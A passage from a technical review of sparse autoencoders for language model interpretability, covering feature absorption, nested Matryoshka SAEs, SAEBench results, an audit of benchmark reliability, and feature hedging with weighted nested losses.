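Karvonen and colleagues evaluated SAEs with 16,000 to about a million latents from Gemma Scope, a collection of unnested SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They tested three layers of Gemma-2-2B and three of the larger Gemma-2-9B, and absorption again got worse at larger sizes on both models. Shi and colleagues report the same trend for the 2024 absorption rate, which reached about 0.35 in the survey by Chanin and colleagues and rose with both size and sparsity. This rate and the SAEBench score define absorption quite differently, so the score's loose settings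 are unlikely to explain the trend in ordinary SAEs.

There is no comparable series of nested SAEs up to a million latents on the same models. Gemma Scope 2, the successor collection for the Gemma 3 models, uses nesting. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) describes its SAEs as JumpReLU SAEs with an added Matryoshka loss, and uses those with 16,000 and 262,000 latents on five models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Nested SAEs are therefore already in use well beyond the sizes in the original tests. Comparing the two collections would not isolate the effect of nesting, because the language models also changed.

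A weakness of the SAEBench comparison is that it trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, whatever its size. At an L0 of 40, the average latent fires about 4.9 million times during training in a dictionary of 4,096 but only about 305,000 times in one of 65,536. Karvonen and colleagues caution that larger dictionaries may deserve more training, and they examined training checkpoints only for SAEs with 16,000 latents. The early latents of a Matryoshka SAE fire far more often than the average latent, so short training may affect them less. Part of the Matryoshka SAEs' better scaling could come from this rather than from a better solution at the end of training. However, all designs of the same size saw the same tokens, so this doesn't undermine the gap between them at any one size.

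Averaging over L0 can also distort comparisons between dictionary sizes. Karvonen and colleagues averaged the scores of all SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200. In designs with a sparsity penalty, changing the dictionary size can shift L0, and the effect of that shift on absorption can look like an effect of size. They therefore recommend using the averages to judge trends within a design, not to compare designs, and they also plot the change from 16,000 to 65,000 latents at each L0. TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs avoid most of this problem. Bussmann and colleagues averaged over L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, but even there an average hides how strongly the Matryoshka advantage depends on L0, as it did in the GPT-2 small results of Dalili and Mahdavi.

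### Prefixes that grow with the dictionary

The scaling results also depend on how the sizes of the inner dictionaries change. In Bussmann and colleagues' standard design, the five blocks hold 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 17/32 of the latents. If they kept these fractions at the smaller sizes, the inner dictionaries shrank in proportion to the full one.

| Prefix | 4,096 latents | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents |
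|---|---|---|---|
| First | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |
| Second | 384 | 1,536 | 6,144 |
| Third | 896 | 3,584 | 14,336 |
| Fourth | 1,920 | 7,680 | 30,720 |
| Full dictionary | 4,096 | 16,384 | 65,536 |

Nesting doesn't protect a parent feature from absorption by a child in the same block, so a larger first prefix, which has room for more children, leaves more parents exposed. A first prefix of 128 latents can hold little beyond the broadest features, but one of 2,048 can also hold some fairly specific features alongside their parents, which may be why absorption in Matryoshka SAEs still rises slightly with dictionary size. With the same prefix fractions, a million-latent dictionary would have a first prefix of about 33,000 latents, twice the size of an ordinary SAE that already shows absorption. Keeping the first prefix at a fixed size would avoid this but leave a much larger gap between it and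 the full dictionary for the other prefixes to cover.

An experiment that varied the number of prefixes in 65,536-latent SAEs supports this reasoning. With three prefixes, the first holding 8,192 latents, the SAE reconstructed better than the standard design but had more absorption, so it fell between the standard design and an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. With ten prefixes, the first held only 384 latents. Absorption improved slightly, but the SAE preserved the language model's predictions much less well and its latents were harder to interpret. Since the number of prefixes and the size of the first one changed together, the experiment doesn't show which mattered more. It does show that using more and smaller prefixes to protect general latents in a very large dictionary can make the SAE worse in other ways.

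Cao and colleagues also kept the fractions constant, but they raised L0 in proportion to dictionary size, from 8 at 6,144 latents to 64 at 49,152. At the smallest size, Matryoshka SAEs split letters more and had more overlapping latents than Tree SAEs, but the two were about equal at the larger sizes. The smallest SAE's first prefix held a few hundred latents, so a small first prefix evidently isn't enough to prevent splitting when only eight latents can be active at once.

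### The outermost block

More than half of the latents in the 65,536-latent design are in the last block, where only the full reconstruction counts. Within that block, the training incentives are the same as in an ordinary SAE. Suppose "French river" is too rare a feature to get a latent in an earlier block. In the last block, the SAE can represent it with one latent, or it can use separate latents for the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône and drop the general one. Nothing in the nested loss favours the first option. A latent for place names in an early block would keep firing on all three rivers, but the SAE could still lack a latent for French rivers. Nesting would then confine splitting to narrower concepts instead of preventing it.

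Most of the evidence doesn't cover the last block. First letters and female names are common enough that their latents probably come early in the order. Only the overlap measurements cover the whole dictionary, and they weight every latent equally, so the last block contributes about half of each average. If latents in that block split freely, siblings would share the direction of their missing parent, which would raise the overlap. The lower overlap in Matryoshka SAEs is therefore mildly encouraging. But ordinary SAEs also lose broad concepts, whose directions then recur in many narrow latents, and the whole improvement might come from removing that recurrence. Measuring overlap separately within each block would help distinguish these explanations.

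In the SAE with 36,864 latents, the last block held half of them (18,432) but supplied only about 3 of the 32 active latents on an average token, so each of its latents fired on average on roughly one token in 6,000. But rare and specific concepts are the main reason to train a large dictionary, and researchers looking for them will often have to search the last block.

Random prefixes might protect some parents in this block. Bussmann and colleagues preferred fixed prefixes after comparing the two on 16,384-latent SAEs. However, they used the same benchmark measures, which mostly test common concepts, so the comparison would probably have missed any benefit for rare concepts.

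## Sparse probing and the separation of concepts

First letters are only a convenient test case. If nesting keeps general latents intact, a Matryoshka SAE should also be better at detecting a concept with a single latent and at removing or changing one concept without disturbing others, which are both things researchers want SAEs to do. On SAEBench's tests of these abilities, nested SAEs have a small and uneven advantage in detection and a much clearer one in separating concepts, but a 2026 audit found serious faults in two of the three separation tests.

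### Finding a concept with one latent

SAEBench measures detection by $k$-sparse probing. Karvonen and colleagues built 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions in short biographies, product types and sentiment in Amazon reviews, the language of a document, the programming language of a code file, and the topic of a news article. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, cut off after 128 tokens. The benchmark averages each latent's activation over the tokens of a text and picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative training texts. It then trains a logistic regression on only those $k$ averages and reports its accuracy on the test texts, for $k$ of 1, 2 and 5.

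Absorption should lower the score at $k = 1$. If a latent for nursing does not activate on biographies of midwives because a midwife latent already includes the nursing direction, a classifier that uses only the nursing latent will misclassify those biographies. At $k = 2$, it can also use the midwife latent. A design with less absorption should therefore have its largest lead at $k = 1$.

Averaging over tokens weakens this effect. Suppose a latent fails to fire on 49% of the words it should fire on. If each positive text contains only one word it should fire on, the latent misses 49% of the texts. If each contains ten and the failures are independent, it misses fewer than one text in a thousand. Real failures are not independent, since the latent fails on the same word every time, but most biographies of nurses contain several different relevant words. The test is therefore more sensitive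 to a concept split across many latents than to one whose latent misses a few words.

The rule for choosing latents can also select a narrow latent over a more accurate general one. Suppose a general latent fires at strength 2 on 90% of positive texts and 10% of negative ones, while a narrow latent fires at strength 10 on 20% of positive texts and never on negative ones. The difference between the positive and negative averages is 1.6 for the general latent and 2.0 for the narrow one, so the benchmark picks the narrow latent. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the narrow latent gives 60% accuracy, while the general one would have given 90%. Absorbing latents can be this strong, as in the original absorption case, where the latent for "short" fired about five times as strongly as the "starts with S" latent.

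### Probing results

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs* (2024) called its probing results mixed. It found no gain over BatchTopK for its SAE with 36,864 latents on layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B. The scores also did not rise steadily from the smallest prefix to the full dictionary, although each prefix contains all the latents of the smaller ones. The researchers suspected that the selection rule was at fault, and the example above shows how an extra latent can lower the score.

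In the 2025 experiments on layer 12, Bussmann and colleagues found a steadier advantage at $k = 1$, where Matryoshka SAEs scored higher than BatchTopK SAEs at every L0 and highest among all seven designs at the lower L0 values. Karvonen and colleagues likewise count sparse probing among the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best, but they add that scores fall within a narrow range across all designs, sizes and sparsity levels. The highest one-latent scores in their suite came from ReLU SAEs with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. ReLU SAEs also had the worst absorption scores, so one-latent probing scores evidently depend on much besides absorption.

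Differences this small could be partly noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's tests five times with different random seeds on the same SAE, an unnested one with 65,000 latents from the Gemma Scope collection. Its one-latent accuracy averaged 0.722, and Chanin calculated that two single scores must differ by about 0.035 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. At $k = 5$, the average was 0.852 and the threshold was 0.012. Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at all five L0 values, which is better evidence than a lead at one, though the five comparisons share the same tasks.

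Chanin also tested deliberately damaged SAEs, using a smaller SAE and fewer tasks. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.744 at $k = 5$, compared with 0.858 for the trained one, so a good SAE has little room to outscore a random one. Shuffling the decoder directions among the latents barely changed the score (0.857), because sparse probing uses only the latent activations. Sparse probing would therefore miss a fault that affects only what a latent adds to the reconstruction.

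### Comparison with ordinary probes

Karvonen and colleagues report that all their SAEs clearly beat a baseline that reads $k$ coordinates of the activation vector. The baseline scored 0.65 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. It is a weak baseline because there is no reason to expect a language model to store a concept in one coordinate. An ordinary linear probe can use all the coordinates.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this harder comparison. They collected 113 binary classification datasets, from grammatical acceptability to headlines about particular politicians, and trained probes on layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods, all trained on the original activations.

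They mainly asked whether adding SAE probes helps a researcher who already has the baselines. For each dataset, they chose the method that scored best on validation data and then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. They also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression when the training data contained wrong labels.

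Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAE probes on eight datasets whose test texts differed from the training texts, and the probes often did worse than logistic regression. For example, one latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, and 0.5 is guessing. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, because the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. A latent with a broader meaning might have worked in both languages, but this experiment did not test nested SAEs.

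In a separate experiment, Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs, including Matryoshka SAEs, on Gemma-2-2B. They used the SAEBench suite's SAEs with 16,000 latents, trained probes on 16 latents at a time, and took the best L0 for each design. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and the scores varied by much more than the improvement. This was an insensitive test of nesting because 16 latents can cover many of the exceptions that a single latent misses, and the SAEBench designs differ more clearly at 65,000 latents than at 16,000. It still shows that any gain from nesting is small when a classifier can combine several latents.

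Other studies have reported good results for SAE probes, and the choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. On 60 of their datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues built SAE probes from each latent's maximum activation over all tokens. These probes beat baselines that used only the last token on 19.6% of the datasets, but the figure fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use the whole text. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that such studies also differ in their classifiers and in how they select latents, and recommends comparisons that hold the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed. Nobody has yet shown that nested SAEs detect concepts better than ordinary probes. The remaining advantage of nested SAEs would be that a person can read what each latent stands for.

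### Automated interpretability

SAEBench uses the language model GPT-4o mini to test how interpretable latents are. The model describes a latent based on texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict which of 14 new passages activate the latent. Four of the passages are chosen because they activate it, and ten are drawn at random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents.

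In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored about as well as BatchTopK SAEs and better than many of the other designs, with every SAE scoring between 0.84 and 0.88. Latents from the early prefixes scored slightly better than those of comparable BatchTopK SAEs, and later latents scored slightly worse. They thought this might be noise, but also suggested that later latents may be harder to describe because they have to complement the earlier ones.

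Absorption barely affects this score. If a latent for female names doesn't activate on "Lily", the judge makes a mistake only when one of the ten random passages contains "Lily" and no other female name.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether an SAE separates two concepts that occur together in the data. In one SAEBench case, Karvonen and colleagues first train a linear classifier on a biased set of biographies that contains only male professors and female nurses. The classifier can tell the groups apart by profession or by gender, and it learns to use both. On a balanced set, which also contains female professors and male nurses, its reliance on gender causes mistakes.

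The next step is to find the latents that contribute most to a separate classifier for gender and set a fixed number of them to zero. If these latents carry gender and nothing else, the first classifier can no longer use gender and has to rely on profession. The score compares the improvement with the largest one possible:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

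All three accuracies are measured on the balanced set. $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If the biased classifier improves from 70% to 85% and the oracle reaches 95%, the score is $15/25 = 0.6$. The benchmark averages over four pairs of professions and four pairs of product categories. For the product categories, the unwanted signal is whether a review is positive or negative.

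All three failures of ordinary SAEs can lower this score. Suppose that 100 narrow latents, for "she", "her" and individual names, each carry an equal share of the female direction. Setting 20 of them to zero would remove only a fifth of it. If a single general latent fired on all these words, setting it to zero would remove nearly all of the direction. Composition can lower the score in a different way, because setting a "female nurse" latent to zero removes part of the profession signal along with gender.

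Poorer reconstruction cannot explain a high score. The benchmark adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after changing the latents, so any gender information the SAE failed to capture stays in the activation vector, where the classifier can still use it. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct slightly worse, which would lower their scores, yet they had the best SCR scores on Gemma-2-2B. Bussmann and colleagues also found them well ahead of all six other designs.

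### Separating professions, and moving Paris to Japan

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this test to datasets without a built-in bias. It uses five professions and five product categories, and trains one classifier for each. For each class $i$, it sets the latents most relevant to that class to zero and measures how much the accuracy of every classifier $j$ drops. If $D_{i,j}$ is that drop, the score is

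$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\text{mean}}\; D_{i,j} - \underset{i\neq j}{\text{mean}}\; D_{i,j}$$

If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the other classifiers' by 2 points on average, dentists contribute 0.18 to the TPP average. TPP does not always favour general latents. A good "health professional" latent that the SAE uses for both dentists and nurses would lower the score. Matryoshka SAEs nevertheless had the best TPP scores in both 2025 papers. In the 2024 experiments they beat BatchTopK SAEs at nearly every dictionary size and number of removed latents.

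RAVEL, a test by Jing Huang and colleagues, changes what the language model outputs instead of what a classifier reads. In one case, the test encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, and puts the result back into the model. The model should then complete a sentence about Paris's country with "Japan" but still give French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. The cases cover cities and Nobel Prize winners.

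A "Paris" latent that has absorbed the directions for France, the French language and Europe would fail this test, since copying it changes all three attributes. RAVEL learns which latents to copy instead of copying a fixed number, so spreading an attribute over several latents should lower the score only slightly, as long as those latents carry nothing else. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on this test too. A supervised method that learned its own directions reached 0.87, while the unnested Gemma Scope SAEs in Chanin's audit scored about 0.70.

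### Sparsity, number of latents and dictionary size

SCR and sparse probing scores tend to peak at moderate L0, whereas TPP and RAVEL scores were highest at an L0 above 400. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a strict sparsity limit forces several concepts into one latent, which makes them harder to separate. Since Matryoshka SAEs often lose their lead above an L0 of 200, someone who chooses L0 for the best TPP or RAVEL score may gain little from nesting.

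The ranking of SAE designs also depends on how many latents are set to zero. SCR and TPP are measured with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 or 500 latents zeroed, and the main results use 20, which is few enough for a person to inspect. The designs ranked in roughly the same order from 5 to 50 latents, but that order did not hold at 500. This may be because ordinary SAEs contain most of the same information spread across more latents, so zeroing enough of them covers it. Nesting would then let a researcher remove a concept with fewer latents.

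As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR scores at a fixed number of removed latents fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the fall to splitting. They considered another explanation, that 20 latents are a smaller part of a larger dictionary, but the pattern persisted when they varied the number removed from 5 to 500. ReLU SAEs also improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although their scores remained the lowest. The 2024 experiments had also found that Matryoshka SAEs improved with size, but in those experiments BatchTopK SAEs stayed about the same instead of declining.

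Chanin's results for two unnested Gemma Scope SAEs, both on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, show roughly how large these changes are. The thresholds come from the repeated runs on the larger SAE and apply to comparisons between two single scores. The two SAEs may have different L0s, so dictionary size may not explain all the differences.

| Test | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Smallest reliable difference |
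|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.871 | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.363 | 0.263 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.069 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| RAVEL | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.016 |

The larger SAE scored more than a quarter lower on SCR than the smaller one, though its latents were easier to describe. Its RAVEL score was slightly higher, so not every measure of separation gets worse in a larger ordinary SAE. The TPP scores are less useful because they differ by only 0.024, well below the smallest reliable difference.

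Noise is unlikely to explain the nested SAEs' lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues report a margin of 30–40%. Even if that margin is relative, it would be 0.08 to 0.11 on a score of 0.263, about three times the threshold.

### Whether the tests measure quality

A repeatable score may not measure what it is meant to. Chanin tested SCR and TPP on artificial data with known features and compared the scores with how closely each SAE's decoder directions matched the true ones. With ten latents removed, the correlation with this match was 0.65 for SCR and −0.03 for TPP. With 500 removed, SCR's correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with ten removed, an SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. In variations of the artificial data, the SCR correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

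Chanin also tracked two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. With 500 latents removed, both SCR and TPP declined during training. Based on these results, he recommends that researchers stop using both tests. This weakens the case for nesting considerably, since much of the evidence that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better came from SCR and TPP. RAVEL did better in the audit. Its main score was highly repeatable and fell from 0.70 to 0.29 when Chanin shuffled the decoder directions. He could not compare it with known features because it needs a real language model.

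With ten latents removed, SCR fell during training in both BatchTopK SAEs but in neither Matryoshka SAE, and the fall was about twice as steep at an L0 of 50 as at 100. Chanin treats a score that falls with training as a sign of a faulty test, but this decline could also reflect a real change in the SAEs. Training may gradually move an ordinary SAE towards an absorbing code, and do so faster at low L0, which would make it worse at isolating concepts. Tracking absorption over the same training runs would help to decide between the two explanations.

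In the same audit, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in the number of nested levels, using three random seeds for each. The best-scoring version was different for each seed on one-latent probing and on SCR with five or ten latents removed. These tests can detect a large gap between a nested and an ordinary SAE, but one run per version is not enough to choose between similar forms of nesting.

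### No lead on Pythia-160M or the chess model

Matryoshka SAEs lost their SCR advantage on Pythia-160M, which Karvonen and colleagues attribute to the small model's weaker representations. They may be right, but the score is already divided by the improvement an oracle classifier achieves on the same model, which should correct for part of this weakness.

The chess test used a model trained on chess games. Unlike in language models, the relevant features are known, because the board position gives the correct answer at every move. Bussmann and colleagues measured how well individual latents matched predefined board features and how well the latents together could reconstruct the position. They compared Matryoshka SAEs with ReLU, P-annealing, Gated and TopK SAEs.

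Bussmann and colleagues found no clear difference between the designs on either measure, except that Matryoshka SAEs declined slightly above an L0 of 150. Each design tended to score best below that point, and the best scores were about equal. They gave more weight to Gemma-2-2B because they were interested in large language models.

The chess result is not strong evidence against nesting as a remedy for absorption. Many board features are specific, such as a particular piece on a particular square. Absorption mainly damages general latents, while specific ones still fire where they should. A test with more general features, such as "White has a piece on this square", might have favoured nesting. But the result does show that nesting did not improve the overall recovery of known features from this network.

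### Whether lower absorption causes the better scores

Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B have less absorption and better SCR, TPP and RAVEL scores, but this does not establish that the lower absorption causes the better scores. Nesting also reduces splitting and overlap between decoder directions, and makes the early latents fire much more often. Any of these changes could improve scores when a test removes only 20 latents. The absorption test also uses the first letters of words, while the other tests use professions, products and cities. No study has measured both absorption and separation on the same concepts.

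Results across L0 give mixed evidence that absorption harms other benchmark scores. As L0 rose, absorption fell and TPP and RAVEL scores improved. SCR and sparse probing scores stopped improving at moderate L0 even though absorption continued to fall, so something else must limit them at high L0.

Bussmann and colleagues varied the nesting in several models, each with 65,536 latents and trained on 200 million tokens. One variant weighted each reconstruction error by the number of latents that the prefix added, so the small prefixes counted for less. Another used three prefixes instead of five. Both had more absorption and lower SCR scores than the standard design. This is what we would expect if absorption lowered SCR scores, but weakening the nesting changes its other effects too, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of absorption.

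In a standard Matryoshka SAE, the errors of the larger prefixes also affect the training of the early latents. A third variant blocked this influence, so each block of latents learned only from its own reconstruction. At low L0 it had less absorption than the standard design, but its sparse probing and SCR scores were worse. Lower absorption is therefore not enough by itself to improve these scores. The early latents may have been less useful for other reasons, and the variant's reconstructions also preserved the language model's predictions less well.

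Changes other than nesting can also raise the scores. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) compared Matryoshka SAEs trained with and without a masking step, both nested. Masking generally improved sparse probing and improved or matched SCR, with a few losses at higher L0.

A direct test would repair absorption in a trained SAE. For a known pair such as "female" and "Lily", a researcher could make the female latent fire on "Lily" and subtract the same amount of the female direction from the Lily latent's contribution. The reconstruction and all other latents would stay the same. If repairing many names this way raised a BatchTopK SAE's SCR score for gender close to that of a Matryoshka SAE, absorption would be the main cause of the gap. If the score hardly changed, the advantage of nesting would have to have another cause.

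## Feature hedging and how strongly to nest

The argument for nesting assumes that an inner dictionary with no room for a "Lily" latent will learn a clean latent for female names. David Chanin, first author of the paper that named absorption, questioned this in a forum comment soon after the first Matryoshka results appeared. He had trained an SAE with one latent on artificial data with a parent feature and two child features, and the latent learned the parent with part of each child mixed in. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Feature Hedging* that this mixing, which they call hedging, affects every narrow SAE, including the inner dictionaries, so a Matryoshka SAE trades absorption for hedging.

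If they are right, stronger nesting is not always better. Absorption scores alone can't be used to choose the best strength, because a latent that mixes in too much of its children still fires whenever it should.

### How hedging differs from absorption

The same parent and child features can produce absorption or hedging, depending on how many latents the SAE has for them. The sparsity limit favors absorption when there are two latents, while reconstruction error favors hedging when there is only one, which then covers the parent well and the child a little.

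| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity limit | Reconstruction error |
| Latents for the two features | Two | One |
| Parent latent's encoder | Subtracts the child's direction | Adds some of the child's direction |
| Parent latent's decoder | Stays clean | Adds a similar amount of the child's direction |
| Parent latent's activation when the child is present | Too low, or zero | Too high |
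| Relation between the features | Hierarchy, or nearly | Any correlation |
| Larger dictionary | Makes it worse | Makes it better |

The last row shows why a smaller dictionary does not solve the problem of absorption, and why there is concern about Matryoshka SAEs, whose general latents all come from small dictionaries.

### One latent for a parent and a child

The earlier example had perpendicular directions $d_1$ and $d_2$ of length 1, with the parent alone on 15% of inputs and both features on 5%. Suppose that an inner dictionary has one latent and no offset vectors, and that training minimises only the inner reconstruction error. If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from $d_1$ towards $d_2$ and fires in proportion to how far the input extends in that direction, the average error is

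$$E(\theta) = 0.25 - 0.15\cos^2\theta - 0.05(\cos\theta+\sin\theta)^2$$

A clean parent latent, at $\theta = 0$, leaves an error of 0.05, all from the missing child. The error is lowest, at about 0.035, when the angle is 17 degrees and the latent points along $d_1 + 0.30\,d_2$. The tilt adds 0.08 to the error on each input with the parent alone, but it cuts the error on each input with both features from 1 to 0.45. The frequencies are invented, so the angle illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate for a language model.

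In a Matryoshka SAE, the full reconstruction limits the tilt, because the full dictionary has a latent for the child and tilting the parent latent does not improve its reconstruction. When both errors count equally, the tilt is the nine degrees calculated earlier. Adding more prefixes would not remove the tilt, since some would still contain the parent latent without the child latent.

Chanin and colleagues plotted similar loss curves for one latent whose encoder and decoder share a direction. They used the same three-to-one ratio, with the parent alone on 30% of inputs and both features on 10%. The loss was lowest between the parent's direction and the sum of the parent's and child's directions, and an L1 penalty of 0.1 did not move the minimum. When they swapped the two frequencies, the minimum was still between those directions. By the formula above, it is about 40 degrees from the parent's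 direction, close to an equal mixture.

### Hedging in simulations

Chanin and colleagues calculated the loss curves to explain a pattern they had seen in simulations. They had trained SAEs with one latent on two perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 1 occurred on 25% of inputs, and they varied how often feature 2 accompanied it.

| Relation | Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Result |
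|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The latent learned feature 1 alone |
| Hierarchy | 20% | 0% | The latent added about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | The latent added some of feature 2 at a low L1 penalty, but none at a high one |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | The latent subtracted some of feature 2 |

For a single latent without offsets, the calculation gives a share of 0.24 in the hierarchy case, which matches the observed share of a quarter. In the independent case, the decoder's offset vector picked up feature 2 at a strength of 0.2, the frequency of that feature. Chanin and colleagues interpret the offset as a latent that is always on, which makes it a parent of every feature.

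A higher sparsity penalty helped only with positive correlation. In that case, a mixed latent also fires on inputs that contain feature 2 alone, and the penalty discourages these extra activations. In a strict hierarchy, the child never occurs alone, so mixing it in causes no extra activations. With negative correlation, the subtracted part only makes the latent fire less. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE two latents, it recovered both features in the two correlated cases, even at a low penalty, so correlation did not cause hedging there without a shortage of latents.

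### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging by adding latents to an SAE. If an existing latent has mixed in a feature that lacks its own latent, and a new latent learns that feature, the old latent's decoder direction should lose that feature's component. Absorption would instead change the old latent's encoder and leave its decoder direction unchanged.

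They trained an SAE with $L$ latents on 250 million tokens, added 64 new latents to a copy, and trained both versions on another 250 million. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference between the two versions in decoder direction $i$. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\Big(\|P_{\text{new}}\,\delta_i\| - \|P_{\text{rand}}\,\delta_i\|\Big)$$

$P_{\text{new}}$ projects $\delta_i$ onto the space spanned by the new latents, and $P_{\text{rand}}$ projects it onto the space spanned by 64 random directions. A value above zero means that the old latents changed along the new ones more than chance would explain.

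On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It fell as the dictionary grew but was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested. L0 had much less effect, although BatchTopK SAEs hedged more at very low L0. They also appeared to hedge more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages mixing positively correlated features.

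In one case, they added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent fired on links to CSS files, which control the appearance of web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in links to CSS files and other kinds of file. Hedging predicts this pattern for a general latent and one of its special cases.

The trend with size comes partly from how hedging is measured. Adding 64 latents enlarges an SAE of 128 latents by half but one of 65,536 by only 0.1%. In the larger SAE, most old latents are unrelated to the new ones, so their near-zero changes pull the average down. A low average therefore doesn't rule out strong hedging in a few latents.

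The first prefix of the Gemma-2-2B Matryoshka design has 2,048 latents, which is in the range where Chanin and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs hedged most. Those measurements did not include inner dictionaries. The early latents of a Matryoshka SAE also learn from the larger reconstructions, so they should hedge less than an ordinary SAE of the same width.

### Weighting the nested losses

Absorption subtracts the child from the parent latent's encoder, while hedging adds it. Chanin and colleagues proposed to balance the two by giving each reconstruction its own weight $\beta_m$:

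$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}} \beta_m\left(\|x-\hat{x}_m\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}_m\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The term $\mathcal{S}_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents, which BatchTopK SAEs do not need. Setting every weight to 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE, and setting every weight except the last to 0 gives an ordinary SAE. Chanin and colleagues call the general version a balance Matryoshka SAE.

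In the example with 15% and 5%, the balance between hedging and absorption depends on the weight $\beta$ of the inner reconstruction, with the full reconstruction weighted at 1. The reconstruction errors tilt the parent latent by an angle $\theta$, where $\tan 2\theta = \tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\beta/(1+\beta)$. This raises the parent latent's activation by a fraction $\tan\theta$ when the child is present. For absorption, in the family of SAEs from the earlier proof with the same L1 penalty $\lambda$ on all latents, the loss is lowest when the parent latent loses a fraction $\lambda/(2\beta)$ of its activation. The table gives each effect calculated without the other, using $\lambda = 0.1$.

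| Inner weight $\beta$ | Tilt towards the child | Rise in activation from hedging | Drop in activation from absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary SAE) | 0° | 0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 4° | 7% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 6° | 11% | 10% |
| 1 (standard Matryoshka SAE) | 9° | 16% | 5% |
| Inner loss only | 17° | 30% | 0% |

The two effects nearly cancel at a weight of 0.5, though the weight at which they balance depends on $\lambda$ and the features' frequencies. Even at 0.5, the decoder direction is about six degrees off the parent feature's. Weighting can therefore correct the parent latent's activation strength more easily than its direction.

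Chanin and colleagues tested different weights $\beta$ on the inner loss, using artificial data with a parent that occurred on 25% of inputs and three children, each present in 15% of the parent's cases. The inner dictionary had one latent. Without an inner loss, the SAE absorbed the children. When early latents learned only from the inner loss, it hedged. At $\beta = 0.25$, the SAE's latents matched the true features almost perfectly. All versions started training from the correct solution so that they would learn the latents in the same order. The result therefore shows that training at this weight leaves a good solution nearly unchanged, but it doesn't show whether training would find that solution from a random start.

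Real children differ in frequency, so no single weight works for all of them. In the example, the tilt from hedging grows as the child accompanies the parent more often, but the drop from absorption, $\lambda/(2\beta)$, stays the same. At any fixed weight, a common child should therefore tend towards hedging and a rare one towards absorption. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern with children that occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's cases. The best weight, about 0.17, still left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. They suggest learning a separate weight for each latent but did not test this.

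### Balance Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B

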